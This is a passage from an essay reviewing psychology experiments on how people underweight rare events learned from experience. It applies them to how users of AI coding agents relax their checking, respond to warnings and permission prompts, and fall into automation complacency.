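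Larger stakes have had a modest effect in the range that experimenters can afford. Wulff and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hau and colleagues paid ten times the usual amount. People sampled much more, 33 draws instead of 11, but a gap of 13 points remained. This is some evidence that higher stakes make people look harder but don't eliminate the gap. Even the increased payments were small, though. In the 2017 experiment, the students took home about $11 on average, and Erev and colleagues set each student's attendance fee so that nobody could leave with less than 10 shekels, or roughly $2.60. Nobody in that experiment could lose their own money, and the stakes were far smaller than the loss of a company.

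Hypothetical losses can be as large as the experimenter likes, but people may not take them seriously. In a pilot study by Erev and colleagues that used hypothetical payoffs, more than 30% of participants said they would choose a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 1,000 and a 90% chance of gaining 1 over getting nothing, even though the gamble loses about 99 on average. Erev and colleagues then stopped using hypothetical payoffs. Kahneman and Tversky's loss of 5,000 was also hypothetical, so the 20% who accepted it should be treated with some caution. The hypothetical payoff may also help explain why Erev and colleagues found much weaker signs of overweighting when people read the odds, although they suspect that their events, at 1 in 20 and 1 in 100, weren't rare enough.

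Researchers can study real catastrophes outside the laboratory, but they can't control what people know. Barron and Yechiam's paper includes a field study of reactions to suicide bombings. Immediately after an attack, people thought that the risk had gone down, yet they behaved more cautiously. This fits the paper's laboratory experiment, where the share of risky choices was 77% after a round without a loss and 56% after a round with one. These results suggest that a catastrophe can restore caution for a while, even among people who don't expect another one soon.

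The experiments also differ from agent use in how soon people learn the outcome. Participants saw it as a number as soon as they had chosen, whereas an agent's mistake may go unnoticed in a codebase for months. Olschewski and colleagues point to some evidence, mostly from gambles with stated odds, that people take more risks when the outcome lies further in the future. If that also holds for choices learned from experience, the laboratory results would understate the problem when damage is slow and hidden.

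Fear may work in the opposite direction. Olschewski and colleagues note that people choosing between medicines with unpleasant side effects seem to pay less attention to probabilities and more to how they feel about the worst outcome. Someone who can vividly imagine losing a client's data may keep checking an agent's work even after a thousand sessions without a failure. Participants in a laboratory experiment have little reason to feel that kind of fear about losing 32 points.

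Olschewski and colleagues also describe a case where behaviour in a real market contradicts the laboratory finding. People who learn from experience in experiments tend to avoid options with a small chance of a large gain, but stock-market investors, who have plenty of experience, seem to prefer shares that offer such a chance. One possible reason is that investors also read statistics and hear what happened to other people, while participants in most experiments see only the results of their own draws. Agent users are more like the investors in this respect, since they can read stories such as Crane's.

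## Why do rare events lose weight, and is that an error?

Psychologists disagree about why people who learn from experience give rare events less weight than people who read the odds do. The competing explanations make different predictions about how agent users will react to a published failure rate and to a failure they have seen.

### Samples with too few rare events

Hertwig and colleagues suggested the most basic cause, which is that small samples often underrepresent rare events. Their students drew only about 15 outcomes per problem, and on average 78% of the students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied.

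A small sample is more likely to contain too few rare events than too many. Suppose 1,000 people each press a button 20 times, and the button pays out a tenth of the time. The expected number of payouts per person is two. About 285 people will see exactly two, 323 will see more, and 392 will see one or none. The average across all 1,000 is still correct, because some people see four or five. The imbalance gets worse as the event gets rarer or the sample gets smaller.

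Fox and Hadar argued that this explains almost the whole gap, without any new psychology. They used the problem in which students chose between a 2.5% chance of winning 32 and a 25% chance of winning 3. If 100 people try each button eight times, about 82 will see only zeros from the first button, and about 10 will see only zeros from the second. For about 73 of them, the choice looks like one between nothing and a chance of 3. Choosing the second button is then sensible, and it doesn't show how they would treat a 2.5% chance they knew about.

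They then replaced the true probabilities with the frequencies each student had seen. With that change, prospect theory, which gives rare events extra weight, fitted the students' choices about as well as it fitted the choices of students who had read the odds. In a replication, they asked 46 students to estimate the probabilities after sampling, and the estimates were very close to what the students had seen (the median correlation was 0.97). Based on the true probabilities, 60% of choices went against prospect theory, but 63% agreed with it when the students' own estimates were used instead.

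One test is to remove the sampling error and see if the gap disappears. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, let students look at all 100 balls in each of two virtual boxes and keep a tally with pencil and paper. One box offered a small chance of a large prize ($40 or $20), and the other offered a large chance of a smaller prize. The experimenters had adjusted the boxes so that each student found them about equally attractive as described. Students who read the odds chose the rare large prize 56% of the time, compared with 38% for those who had seen every ball. Prospect theory predicted about 62% of the readers' choices but only about 40% of the samplers', even though the samplers had seen the exact frequencies.

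Barron and Ursino also reanalyzed the 2003 experiment with 400 rounds of button presses, keeping only the participants who had met the rare event about as often as expected, roughly half of the total. Choices didn't change significantly in four of the six problems they examined. In the other two, choices shifted, but most still favored the same option.

A more recent experiment, *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap* (Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer, 2022), gives Fox and Hadar more support. It assigned 198 people either to read the odds or to learn them in one of four ways. Some turned over all 40 cards in a deck, knew it was the whole deck, and could see a record of the cards as they chose. Others had no record, or didn't know the deck was complete, or saw only 18 cards. The overall gap was 9.35 percentage points, close to the 9.7 in the 2018 meta-analysis.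 Seeing too few of the rare cards was the only single cause with a statistically reliable effect.

This doesn't rule out the other causes, because the experiment had only about 40 people in each group and could easily have missed a modest effect. Every change moved choices in the expected direction, and there were some signs that people gave rare prizes less weight when they had to rely on memory. But Cubitt and colleagues' estimates count against the strongest version of the underweighting claim. People who had seen representative samples still gave rare events *more* weight than their probability warranted, though somewhat less than readers did.

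People give rare events less weight when they learn about them from experience than from a description, even without sampling error. *Beware of black swans* (De Palma, Abdellaoui and colleagues, 2014), a joint review by researchers including Fox, Hertwig and Erev, accepts this. The claim that the weight falls below the true probability is less well supported and depends more on the task. The best evidence for it comes from experiments with repeated choices, which are also more like everyday use of an agent.

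### Acting on a few remembered experiences

People who have experienced a rare event many times may still not think of it when making a choice. According to the hypothesis of reliance on small samples, people choose as if they recalled only a few of their past experiences and picked the option that did best in those. They may do this even when they have a long and accurate record to draw on.

Erev shows why this leads to underweighting. If an event has probability *p*, a random sample of *k* experiences contains no instance of it with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Most samples miss the event when this is more than a half:

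(1 − *p*)ᵏ > 0.5

Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*k* < log(0.5) / log(1 − *p*)

When *p* = 0.05, most samples of 13 or fewer miss the event. When *p* = 0.001, the same is true of samples of up to about 690. Tang and colleagues report hard-to-reverse damage by coding agents in 1 in 1,870 sessions. At that rate, most samples of up to nearly 1,300 sessions would include no such damage, and a sample of that size can be larger than most users' entire history.

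We can check the hypothesis against the 2017 experiment described earlier, in which students chose between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. If each student recalled nine rounds, the chance that the gamble lost in none of them would be 0.95⁹, or 63%, and the gamble would then seem never to lose. Even one loss among the nine would make it look worse than the sure loss. Students would therefore gamble 63% of the time, which is close to what they did after feedback.

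The match is limited evidence because the number nine was chosen to fit. Using nine rounds gives poor predictions for two other problems from that experiment. When the gamble carried a 10% chance of ending up 40 points worse off, the predicted rate of gambling was 39%, but the students gambled 21% of the time. When it carried a 1% chance of ending up 57 points worse off, the predicted rate was 91% and the actual rate was 47%. The students could see the odds on the screen throughout, and this presumably still held them back.

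Better evidence comes from competitions in which researchers try to predict people's choices. *Humans as intuitive classifiers*, by Erev and Marx, reports that models that assume people rely on small samples won four of these. The organisers had set out to compare models of a different kind, in which people gradually adjust their opinion of each option. But a model can predict choices well without describing how people make them, so these wins don't prove that people draw random samples from memory.

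### The pull of recent outcomes

A simpler explanation is that people rely on the most recent outcomes. A rare event is seldom among them, so it would seldom influence a choice. Hertwig and colleagues tested this by splitting each student's draws into an earlier and a later half. The average payoffs in the later half predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the earlier half.

Data described by Erev suggest that recency isn't the whole explanation. In the data, 128 people each chose 100 times between a sure zero and a gamble with a rare, extreme outcome, and saw what both options paid each time. After a rare loss, they were most willing to gamble three rounds later and most reluctant 11 to 16 rounds later. If recency were the whole explanation, they would have been most reluctant right after the loss, and the effect would then have faded steadily.

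This rise and fall is known as the wavy recency effect. In *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015) derived it from the idea that people look for patterns, then found it in published data. The wave in the data was stronger than their simplest pattern rules implied, so they added an assumption that people sometimes follow trends instead.

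### Choosing by precedent

On this account, people recall the past situations most like the present one and choose what worked best in those. Erev gives an example with two keys. One always pays 0. The other has repeated the sequence −1, −1, −1, +2 for 12 rounds, then paid −1 in each of the next three. It has lost an average of 0.4 per round, but pressing it in round 16 seems intuitively right because a +2 followed every earlier run of three losses. That choice relies on only three of the fifteen rounds, the ones that came right after those runs.

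The same habit misleads people when there is no pattern to find. In what Erev calls the disaster problem, one option gives 0 points, and the other gains 1 point nine times in ten and otherwise loses 10, for an average loss of 0.1 points per round. A person in round 64 might look back for earlier rounds that followed the same three outcomes as the last three.

If the last three rounds were all gains, there are about 44 such precedents. They usually include several losses, and the gamble's average over them is positive 49.5% of the time. If one of the last three rounds was a loss, there are only about five precedents, because few rounds closely follow a loss. There is about a 60% chance that those five or so rounds contain no loss, in which case the gamble seems to win every time. A person who chooses this way is therefore more likely to gamble just after a loss than during a long quiet spell.

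How much weight agent users give a rare failure depends largely on which past cases they regard as similar. Someone asked to approve deleting a storage volume might think of the few deletions they have approved before, or of the thousands of prompts that turned out to be harmless. The button experiments can't show which comparison people would make, since the rounds differed only in their payoffs.

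### Is a short-sighted minority responsible?

An average can also hide large differences between people. *Myopia drives reckless behavior in response to over-taxation* (Spektor and Wulff, 2021) reanalysed an experiment by Yakobi and colleagues with 246 online workers. In each task, the workers chose 100 times between a relatively safe option, one with a 3% chance of an "accident" that lost them 20 points, and one with a 6% chance of the same accident. Yakobi and colleagues were testing how a tax on the middle option would change the workers' choices.

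Spektor and Wulff assumed that people keep a running score for each option and update it after every round:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × latest payoff

When α is 0.1, the score changes slowly and reflects many rounds, while at 0.9 it is little more than the latest payoff. The best-fitting α was 0.15 or less for 64% of people. For another 32% it was 0.85 or more, so only the last round or two affected their choices.

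This short-sighted group averaged 3.08 accidents in the taxed tasks, compared with 1.82 for the others. In the round after an accident, their odds of choosing the safe option were 2.6 times as high as usual, but by the following round there was no detectable effect. The far-sighted group reacted a little less strongly, but their odds of choosing the safe option were still almost 1.4 times as high as usual two rounds after an accident.

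Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022) replied in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* by comparing the running-score model with one in which people average a few randomly remembered rounds. They gave both models the same allowance for random errors, fitted them to each person's choices in some tasks, and then predicted that person's choices in another. The random-memory model predicted better for 157 of the 246 people (64%).

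The running-score model also exaggerated the influence of the latest outcome. In a typical comparison, people chose an option 16 percentage points more often after a round in which it had paid best, but the model predicted a difference of 41 points. One reason is that people repeat their previous choice about 80% of the time, whatever the payoffs. Neither model includes this habit, but leaving it out distorts the running-score model more.

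Erev and colleagues agree that people differ greatly but found no clear division into two types. The running-score model still predicted better for 34% of people, so some of them may consider only the last outcome. The 32% figure is better treated as one model's estimate than as a count of short-sighted people. The size of the remembered sample is also uncertain. Fitting the random-memory model to whole groups gave 10 to 20 rounds, while Spektor and Wulff cite estimates of 24 to 47 from the original analysis.

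### Beliefs that don't match choices

None of these explanations easily accounts for people who seem to overestimate a risk and take it anyway. In the repeated choice between a sure loss of 3 and a 15% chance of losing 20, the 24 students also estimated the chance of the large loss during the last 50 rounds. Barron and Ursino report an average estimate of 27%, though the students had seen the loss in about 16% of rounds. At 27%, the gamble would lose 5.4 points on average, more than the sure loss of 3, yet the students took it 80% of the time. For 15 of the 24, the estimates suggested overweighting but the choices suggested underweighting.

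Barron and Ursino say they have no clear explanation. Erev and Marx suggest that asking about a rare event makes people think of it. In an older experiment they describe, people estimated the chance that a faulty fuel system was the reason a car wouldn't start. Seeing a list of possible fuel-system faults raised the average estimate from 15% to 23%. Careless answers also push up estimates of small probabilities, because there is far more room for error above 15% than below it. So when the students pressed the button, they may not have held the belief they reported.

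The layout of information can have a similar effect even without experience. De Palma and colleagues describe a gamble that pays $150 if a 12-sided die lands on 1 or 2. People tended to give the small chance extra weight when they read it in that form, but their preferences reversed when they read a table with a separate line for each of the twelve faces, ten of them paying nothing. Experience is rather like the table, since every safe session is a separate event that takes up some of the user's attention.

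### When is it reasonable to give a rare event little weight?

In *Sample decisions with description and experience*, Klingebiel and Zhu (2022) argue that much of what looks like underweighting may be sound statistical reasoning. They imagine a manager who can keep an old product that earns $2 million or launch a new one. Of five other firms that launched the new product, one earned $12 million and four earned nothing. The new product earns more on average than the old one if its chance of success is above 1 in 6.

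A manager who knows that the chance of success is 20% can be sure that the new product is better on average, but one who has only seen one success in five can't. If all success rates seemed equally likely beforehand, there is a 26% chance that the true rate is below 1 in 6, which would make the old product better. Choosing the old product would count as underweighting in a standard experiment, but it is a less clear-cut mistake given what this manager knows.

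To separate these situations, Klingebiel and Zhu ran two experiments with 513 people in total. Some drew samples, some read a record of another person's draws, and some read the same frequencies stated as exact probabilities. About a third of the gap came from reading a record rather than exact probabilities, neither of which involves personal experience. People who relied on samples also responded more to the strength of the evidence and more often chose the option with the higher average payoff. Klingebiel and Zhu conclude that underweighting "need not be a bias".

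This defence is weaker for rare, very large losses, because it is based on the chance that an option is better, not on how much better it is. In the earlier example, a 5-minute check that prevents a 100-hour loss saves time on average if the failure rate is above 1 in 1,200. After 1,000 clean sessions, a user who started with the uniform prior can be 57% confident that the rate is below that threshold and checking is a waste of time. But given the same beliefs, the average failure rate is 1 in 1,002, so skipping a check loses about 6 minutes on average, more than the 5 minutes the check takes. The user should therefore keep checking, and a person who goes with the more probable answer will stop too early.

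Another defence is that the world changes. Plonsky and colleagues simulated many kinds of changing environment and found that relying only on experiences that followed the same sequence of outcomes as the current one worked better than relying on the most recent experiences. In *Learning Myopia*, Jones and Sieck gave people a classification task in which each outcome was related to the one before, and found that people adapted their reliance on recent outcomes to the structure of the task. On this view, people make mistakes in the laboratory because they treat a fixed environment as one that could change.

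Erev points out a difficulty with this. In experiments where the situation does change, people often make the opposite mistake and respond too little. He calls this a puzzle and doesn't claim to have solved it.

Agents change, so users have good reason to discount old sessions. But discounting them should make users more careful, since a shorter clean record is weaker evidence of safety. People who rely on small samples, in the psychologists' sense, instead act as if there were no risk when they recall no failures in a few sessions. Using a small sample can be reasonable, but they make an error when they treat it as complete.

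Sampling error, by contrast, isn't a fault in the person. The strongest case for calling the behaviour irrational comes from the students who gambled against their own estimates, but by those estimates each gamble cost them less than a US cent on average, so they had little reason to think hard about it.

### What each explanation predicts for an agent user

All the explanations predict that a user who has run 1,000 sessions without a catastrophic failure will be less careful than someone who has just read an accurate failure rate. No sample of that user's sessions contains a catastrophic failure, whether it's the last session, a random ten or all 1,000. Evidence that experienced users become less careful therefore can't show which explanation is right.

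Telling this user the failure rate would be more informative. If sampling error is the only problem, a believable figure should make them about as careful as a newcomer who reads the same figure. If they base their choices on a few remembered sessions, the figure should have less effect, and that effect should shrink as they have more safe sessions.

The predictions differ much more for a user who has just seen a failure in session 1,001. Applied to agents, they look roughly like this:

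| Explanation | Expected behaviour after the failure |
|---|---|
| Sampling error | Lasting caution, and too much of it if failures are rarer than 1 in 1,001 |
| Small random samples | Hardly any change, since ten remembered sessions include the failure about 1% of the time |
| Strong recency | Sharp caution for a session or two, then a return to old habits |
| Choosing by precedent | Caution mostly in situations that resemble the failure |

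After a first failure following 1,000 clean sessions, a careful reasoner who started with a uniform prior would roughly double their estimate of the risk, from 1 in 1,002 to 2 in 1,003. A user who took their own record at face value would now put the risk at about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were 1 in 5,000, that estimate would be five times too high, and the user would need about 4,000 more clean sessions to correct it.

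The prediction from small random samples is almost certainly too extreme, because it assumes that all 1,001 sessions are equally easy to remember. Few people would forget the session that destroyed their database as readily as one that fixed a typo. The experiments behind these explanations used losses of a few points, so they don't show how much longer people remember a disaster.

How long a user stays cautious after a failure also depends on what they do next. Someone who keeps using the agent but reads every command will see that nearly all of them were harmless, and may relax again. Someone who gives up agents gets no such evidence, so their avoidance could last for years. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (Plonsky and Erev, 2017) found that rare losses produced a wavy reaction only when people could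 also see what the option they had passed up would have paid. So if agent users' caution dips and then recovers after a failure, this should happen mainly among those who keep the agent running.

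## Do warnings and published incidents offset safe experience?

Many agent users have read a vendor's warning or a story like Crane's before they approve their first command, and they come across more such stories as their safe sessions add up. Whether this keeps them careful depends on how people combine what they read with their own experience.

In the 2017 experiment described earlier, students drifted towards the gamble even with the odds on the screen. Jessup, Bishara and Busemeyer (2008) had found something similar in *Feedback Produces Divergence From Prospect Theory in Descriptive Choice*. Everyone in their repeated gambling task could read the probabilities, but only some people also saw the result of each choice, and they gave small probabilities less weight. But when Jessup and colleagues fitted models to each person's choices, feedback seemed to move the decision weights towards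 the true probabilities. So experience may mostly remove the extra weight that people give to rare events when they only read the odds. Goyal and Miyapuram (2019), in *Feedback Influences Discriminability and Attractiveness Components of Probability Weighting in Descriptive Choice*, did report underweighting when people had both stated probabilities and feedback, though only for small chances of a gain.

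Hertwig and Wulff conclude from a wider set of studies that people often give experience more weight than descriptions and sometimes ignore descriptions entirely. Descriptions also have less influence when the task is complex, and supervising an agent is far more complex than choosing between two buttons.

### A warning before or after fifty safe rounds

*The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008) describes the laboratory experiment closest to an agent user's situation. Students chose 100 times between two buttons. One always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents but carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15, a large part of the roughly $21 they took home. Some students read a warning about this loss before they started, and the others read it after 50 rounds. The warning gave the exact probability, and the late version added that the risk had applied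 from the beginning.

At those odds, about 95% of people would get through 50 presses of the risky button without a loss. Anyone who believed the warning would learn nothing new from a run without losses, so both groups should have chosen alike in the last 50 rounds.

In the second experiment, the screen showed what both buttons paid in every round, so all the students in the analysis had seen the same 50 safe outcomes. Those warned early then pressed the risky button 53% of the time, compared with 80% for those warned late. In the third experiment, where students learned of any loss only at the end, the rates were 46% and 71%.

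The late warning still had some effect. In the first experiment, students pressed the risky button 84% of the time before the late warning and roughly 63% after it. Students warned at the start pressed it 44% of the time, but the difference between the groups was not statistically reliable in that experiment.

People tended to repeat their recent choices, so those who had started on the risky button were inclined to keep choosing it. Barron and colleagues estimate that this habit accounts for 10% to 30% of the gap, concentrated in the rounds just after the late warning. They attribute the rest to people giving more weight to a warning that comes first.

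In the fourth experiment, 60 students spent the first 50 rounds watching outcomes without choosing. The timing of the warning then made no reliable difference, and even the students warned at the start later pressed the risky button 77% of the time. An early warning seems to help only if it comes with a decision to make. If so, someone who reads a vendor's warning and then watches a colleague's agent work safely for a month may start using the agent with little of the caution the warning was meant to produce.

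It's less clear that the cautious students chose better. Over 100 rounds, the risky button earned about $1.50 more on average, with a nearly 10% chance of at least one $15 loss. In a fifth experiment, 50 students read the full terms and committed to their choices in advance. Only 28% of those who had to pick one button for all 100 rounds picked the risky one, and those who could split their rounds put 24% of them on it. So the early warning brought people closer to what they choose when fully informed, but lowered their average earnings. A warning about agents could likewise prompt checks that take more time or money than they save.

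Barron and colleagues also describe how, in 1995, the US Food and Drug Administration ordered its strongest type of warning for cisapride, a stomach drug. Use then fell by 17% among first-time users but rose by 2% among repeat users. The pattern fits the experiments, but people who had taken the drug without trouble may also have had better reasons to continue. Similarly, an experienced agent user who ignores a new warning may know that their backups work.

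### When more information makes people bolder

*Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries* (Yechiam, Rakow and Newell, 2015) found that repeated summaries increased people's underweighting of rare events. The study tested a version of the idea that news of other people's failures can offset a clean personal record by supplying the rare events that the record lacks.

In the experiment, 89 students pressed buttons on a grid with two areas of 130 cells each. A press in the safe area nearly always cost 2 pence. A press in the risky area nearly always cost 1 penny, but had a 1-in-200 chance of costing 200. The average cost was about the same in both areas, and the odds stayed on the screen for all 200 rounds. After every second round, one group also saw a count of the outcomes in all the cells. These students chose the risky area 34% more often than students who saw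 only their own results.

Each summary showed 130 cells, each with a 1-in-200 risk of a 200-pence loss, so about 48% of summaries included at least one such loss. Over the whole task, a student would see about 65 of these losses in the summaries, compared with about one from 200 of their own presses in the risky area. But they would also see more than 12,900 cells in which the risky area had cost only a penny. If people judge an option by how often it does better, the risky area would still look better in a summary with one disaster, by 129 cells to 1.

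The students' reactions support this explanation. They became slightly more careful after a summary that included a disaster, but two or more disasters had no more effect than one. Seeing the result of a single random cell from each area made people about as bold as seeing the result of every cell. In a control task where the risky area did worse about half the time, the summaries made no difference.

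Two follow-up experiments found smaller increases of 22% and 16%, and in both the overall effect was just short of statistical significance. In the second, the risky area was roughly a quarter more costly on average, so the extra risk-taking was a mistake as well as a change in preference. The effect's direction is fairly consistent, but its size is uncertain.

Ben Newell, one of the three researchers, described a related experiment in an article that UNSW (2015) republished. People chose 400 times which of three villages to live in. One was safe but paid little, another had frequent disasters that hit a few houses, and the third had rare disasters that hit many. Everyone knew the risks. Some people heard only about disasters that struck their own house, some about any in their village, and some about any in either risky village. The people who heard about the most disasters took the most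 risks. Newell attributed this to full information constantly reminding them that "most of the time nothing bad happens in the risky areas".

He connects this with the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California. As information about earthquakes spread afterwards, house sales suggested that buyers thought the risk was lower than they had before. Yechiam and colleagues note the usual explanation, which is that people had previously overestimated the risk. If so, the information made buyers less afraid by making their estimates more accurate.

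These summaries counted the safe outcomes, which most news about agents doesn't do. The laboratory result therefore applies better to statistics such as OpenAI's tens of millions of monitored runs without a highest-severity alert. Even from a worrying rate of 1 in 1,870, readers learn that 1,869 sessions passed without that kind of damage. Publishing failure rates is still worthwhile because users need them to judge the risk, but we shouldn't assume the numbers will make people more careful.

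A single spectacular case may have a stronger effect. *The day after the disaster*, by Liang, Rakow and colleagues, reports seven experiments like the village task, with 841 people in total. People moved away more readily after a one-off large disaster than after recurrent small ones, though the overall risk was the same. The effect may not last. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study of young drivers who braked and accelerated less sharply for at least two months after a severe collision. In the third month their risky driving increased again, though not to its earlier level. The effect of reading about a stranger's lost database would presumably wear off sooner than that of being in a crash.

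### Warnings about AI errors

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested warnings about AI in three experiments with 616 people. Participants classified images of tissue from imaginary patients by which of two colours covered more of the sample. A simulated AI gave a recommendation for each of 60 images. It was wrong on the 10 images showing one type of sample, none of which appeared among the first ten, so everyone began with a run of good advice. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

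Participants read any warning before the task began. The table gives their error rates on the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% of the recommendations … are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% of the recommendations … are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | nothing about errors | 29% | 19% |
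| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | nothing about errors | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | nothing about errors | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The warning seemed to help in the first two experiments, but in the third it hardly changed how often people copied the AI's mistakes. Both groups with the AI did far worse than people who worked alone throughout. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still helped once the AI was off, because the warned group no longer differed reliably from the group that never had the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ reliably from each other either, so this is weak evidence of a benefit. In the first experiment, results for the two ways of stating the error rate didn't differ reliably, although the average was better for "20% wrong".

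Most people had noticed that the AI made mistakes. In the first experiment, those who read nothing about errors copied the AI's mistakes most often, even though they estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%. Their copying therefore wasn't due to ignorance of the overall rate.

It's hard to say how far this applies to catastrophic agent failures. An AI that is wrong one time in six gives people regular evidence against trusting it, while most agent users have never seen a catastrophe. A warning could matter more for them because it provides information they can't get from their own sessions. But its effect would also have to last through hundreds of safe sessions, whereas these participants finished in under 15 minutes and had nothing to lose from a wrong answer.

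### Warnings that people stop reading

A permission prompt is a warning that users may see dozens of times a day. Conzola's *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness* describes the "familiarity effect" as one of the most consistent findings in research on product warnings. The more familiar people are with a product, the less likely they are to notice, read, remember or comply with its warnings. Conzola adds that how familiar people feel is only loosely related to how much they have used the product. Someone who has watched many demonstrations of coding agents could therefore skim the warnings in their first week of use.

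Hertwig and Wulff likewise list repeated exposure among the factors that weaken alcohol labels and graphic tobacco warnings. A permission prompt differs from a label because it stops the agent until the user responds, but the user can still click without reading it.

Users may approve a prompt because they have stopped reading prompts or because they read it and expect no harm. A new colour or layout might get a user to look again, but it gives no new reason for caution to someone who has read the command and expects it to be harmless. Showing fewer prompts could help with both problems, provided the omitted ones are safe, because each remaining prompt would be less routine and more likely to concern a real danger.

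### Why users and readers disagree

Hertwig and Wulff sort people by whether they have descriptions of a risk, experience of it, both or neither. A security officer who reads incident reports but has never run an agent has only descriptions. A developer who ignores the reports has only experience, and one who reads them has both. When a new model is first used with new permissions, everyone may have little of either.

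Suppose that the officer and a developer with 750 clean sessions both accept the rate of 1 in 1,870. The experiments suggest that the officer will still give failures more weight than the developer when making choices, because the officer has mostly read about sessions that went wrong, while the developer has experienced hundreds that went right. Sharing information won't do much to settle this disagreement, since the developer's 750 sessions barely change the estimate.

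They may also have different periods in mind. Hertwig and Wulff give the example of the nearly 800,000 people who live in the most dangerous zone around Vesuvius, which last erupted in 1944. By a simple statistical rule, someone who has lived there for 20 years without an eruption can be at least 99.9% sure that there won't be one tomorrow. Volcanologists can agree with that and still warn about the coming decades. In the same way, a developer deciding about the next command and an officer planning for the next year can both be right.

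Differences in opinion between users and non-users don't prove that experience changed anyone's mind. Barron and colleagues cite a survey in which people who had drunk alcohol put the risk of a car accident from drinking lower than people who never had. Safe experience could explain this, but people who already thought drinking was dangerous may have avoided it. Similarly, people who fear agents may be less likely to become heavy users. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to survey the same people before they start using agents and again after several hundred sessions.

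### What a vendor's warning can do

The experiments suggest that a well-timed warning can substantially affect early choices. In the two experiments with the clearest results, moving the warning from the fiftieth round to the first reduced risky choices by about 25 percentage points. The experiments don't show that this effect would last through a thousand safe sessions, and the work on familiarity gives reason to doubt that it would.

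The best time for a warning is probably when the user first chooses an approval setting. People who start in an automatic mode by default never make that choice, so their warning could appear when they first give the agent access to something they can't restore. That timing might also suit experienced users, since each new kind of access is a new decision. But Barron and colleagues didn't test whether facing a new decision after long experience restores the advantage of an early warning.

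A warning should give the risk over a period that matters to the user. UNSW's article recommends counting disasters over a span of years, because a phrase such as "one-in-100-year event" can make people think they are safe for the next 99 years. If hard-to-reverse damage occurs in 1 in 1,870 sessions, someone who runs five sessions every working day has about a 49% chance of at least one episode in a year, and a team of ten such users should expect six or seven. These figures are as uncertain as the original estimate, and many such episodes would fall well short of a catastrophe, but they are more useful for planning backups than a rate per session.

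Less evidence supports making the danger more conspicuous. Hotaling, Jarvstad and colleagues used a flash and a tone to mark rare outcomes in two experiments with 326 people in total (*How to Change the Weight of Rare Events in Decisions from Experience*). The cues increased the weight people gave to rare rewards but had no effect on choices when the rare outcome was winning nothing. None of the gambles involved a loss.

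People should also be able to follow the advice after they have tried the risky option. Albarracín, Cohen and Kumkale (2003) describe an experiment that compared messages opposing any use of an alcohol-like product with messages recommending moderation. The two messages worked equally well on people who didn't try the product. Among those who did, the message against any use led to stronger intentions to use it again than the moderation message did. "Never auto-approve" could fail in the same way with a user who tries auto-approval once and finds it convenient. A better instruction might be to auto-approve only where there is a separate backup that the agent can't delete.

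Vendors should be careful about describing what other users do. Hertwig and Wulff explain that stating in a warning how common a behaviour is can make it seem normal. If Claude Code displayed a notice that people approve 97% of prompts, some users might take this as permission to stop reading them.

A warning can even make a product more attractive later. Public Citizen summarises research in which people who saw an advertisement with a warning about side effects at first bought less than people who saw only the benefits. They bought more when they ordered two weeks after the advertisement or when delivery was three months away. They may have remembered the seller as honest after they had stopped thinking about the side effects. This gives agent vendors a reason to repeat a specific warning when a user is about to grant a permission, even if the user accepted it at sign-up.

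## When does using automation lower caution, and when does it raise it?

Pilots, plant operators and drivers supervised automated systems long before AI agents existed. Psychologists call it complacency when people check such a system less than its failure rate and the harm a failure would cause justify. Experiments on complacency resemble agent use more closely than experiments in which people choose between two buttons, because participants have to notice a failure before they can stop it, often while doing something else.

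### Watching a system that seldom fails

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low for some people and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at catching the routine's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied.

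One of the constant routines performed poorly, which suggests that steadiness matters as well as the rarity of failures. The effect also depended on workload. When people had only the monitoring to do, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. Parasuraman and Manzey likewise conclude in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

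The simulated pilots may have cared enough about failures but been looking elsewhere, which is a different problem from underweighting. Participants in the button experiments had nothing else to do and saw every loss, but chose as if losses mattered too little. Both problems could affect agent users, but probably not equally. A developer who watches one agent work is more like the people who only had to monitor, while a developer who runs three agents and answers email in between is more like the busy pilots.

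*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) used reliability levels closer to those of real equipment. In two studies, people flew by hand while watching several displays for failures. They monitored less well when the system was more reliable, and their monitoring of highly reliable systems got worse with experience. In one test, the automation failed only once in three sessions. People also did worse when a display was harder to check. This is relevant to agents because a long shell command takes much more effort to check than a warning light. An earlier account of this research, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), also found that people who reported trusting automation more and using it more often monitored less well. That is a correlation, and trusting people may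 have been less watchful to begin with.

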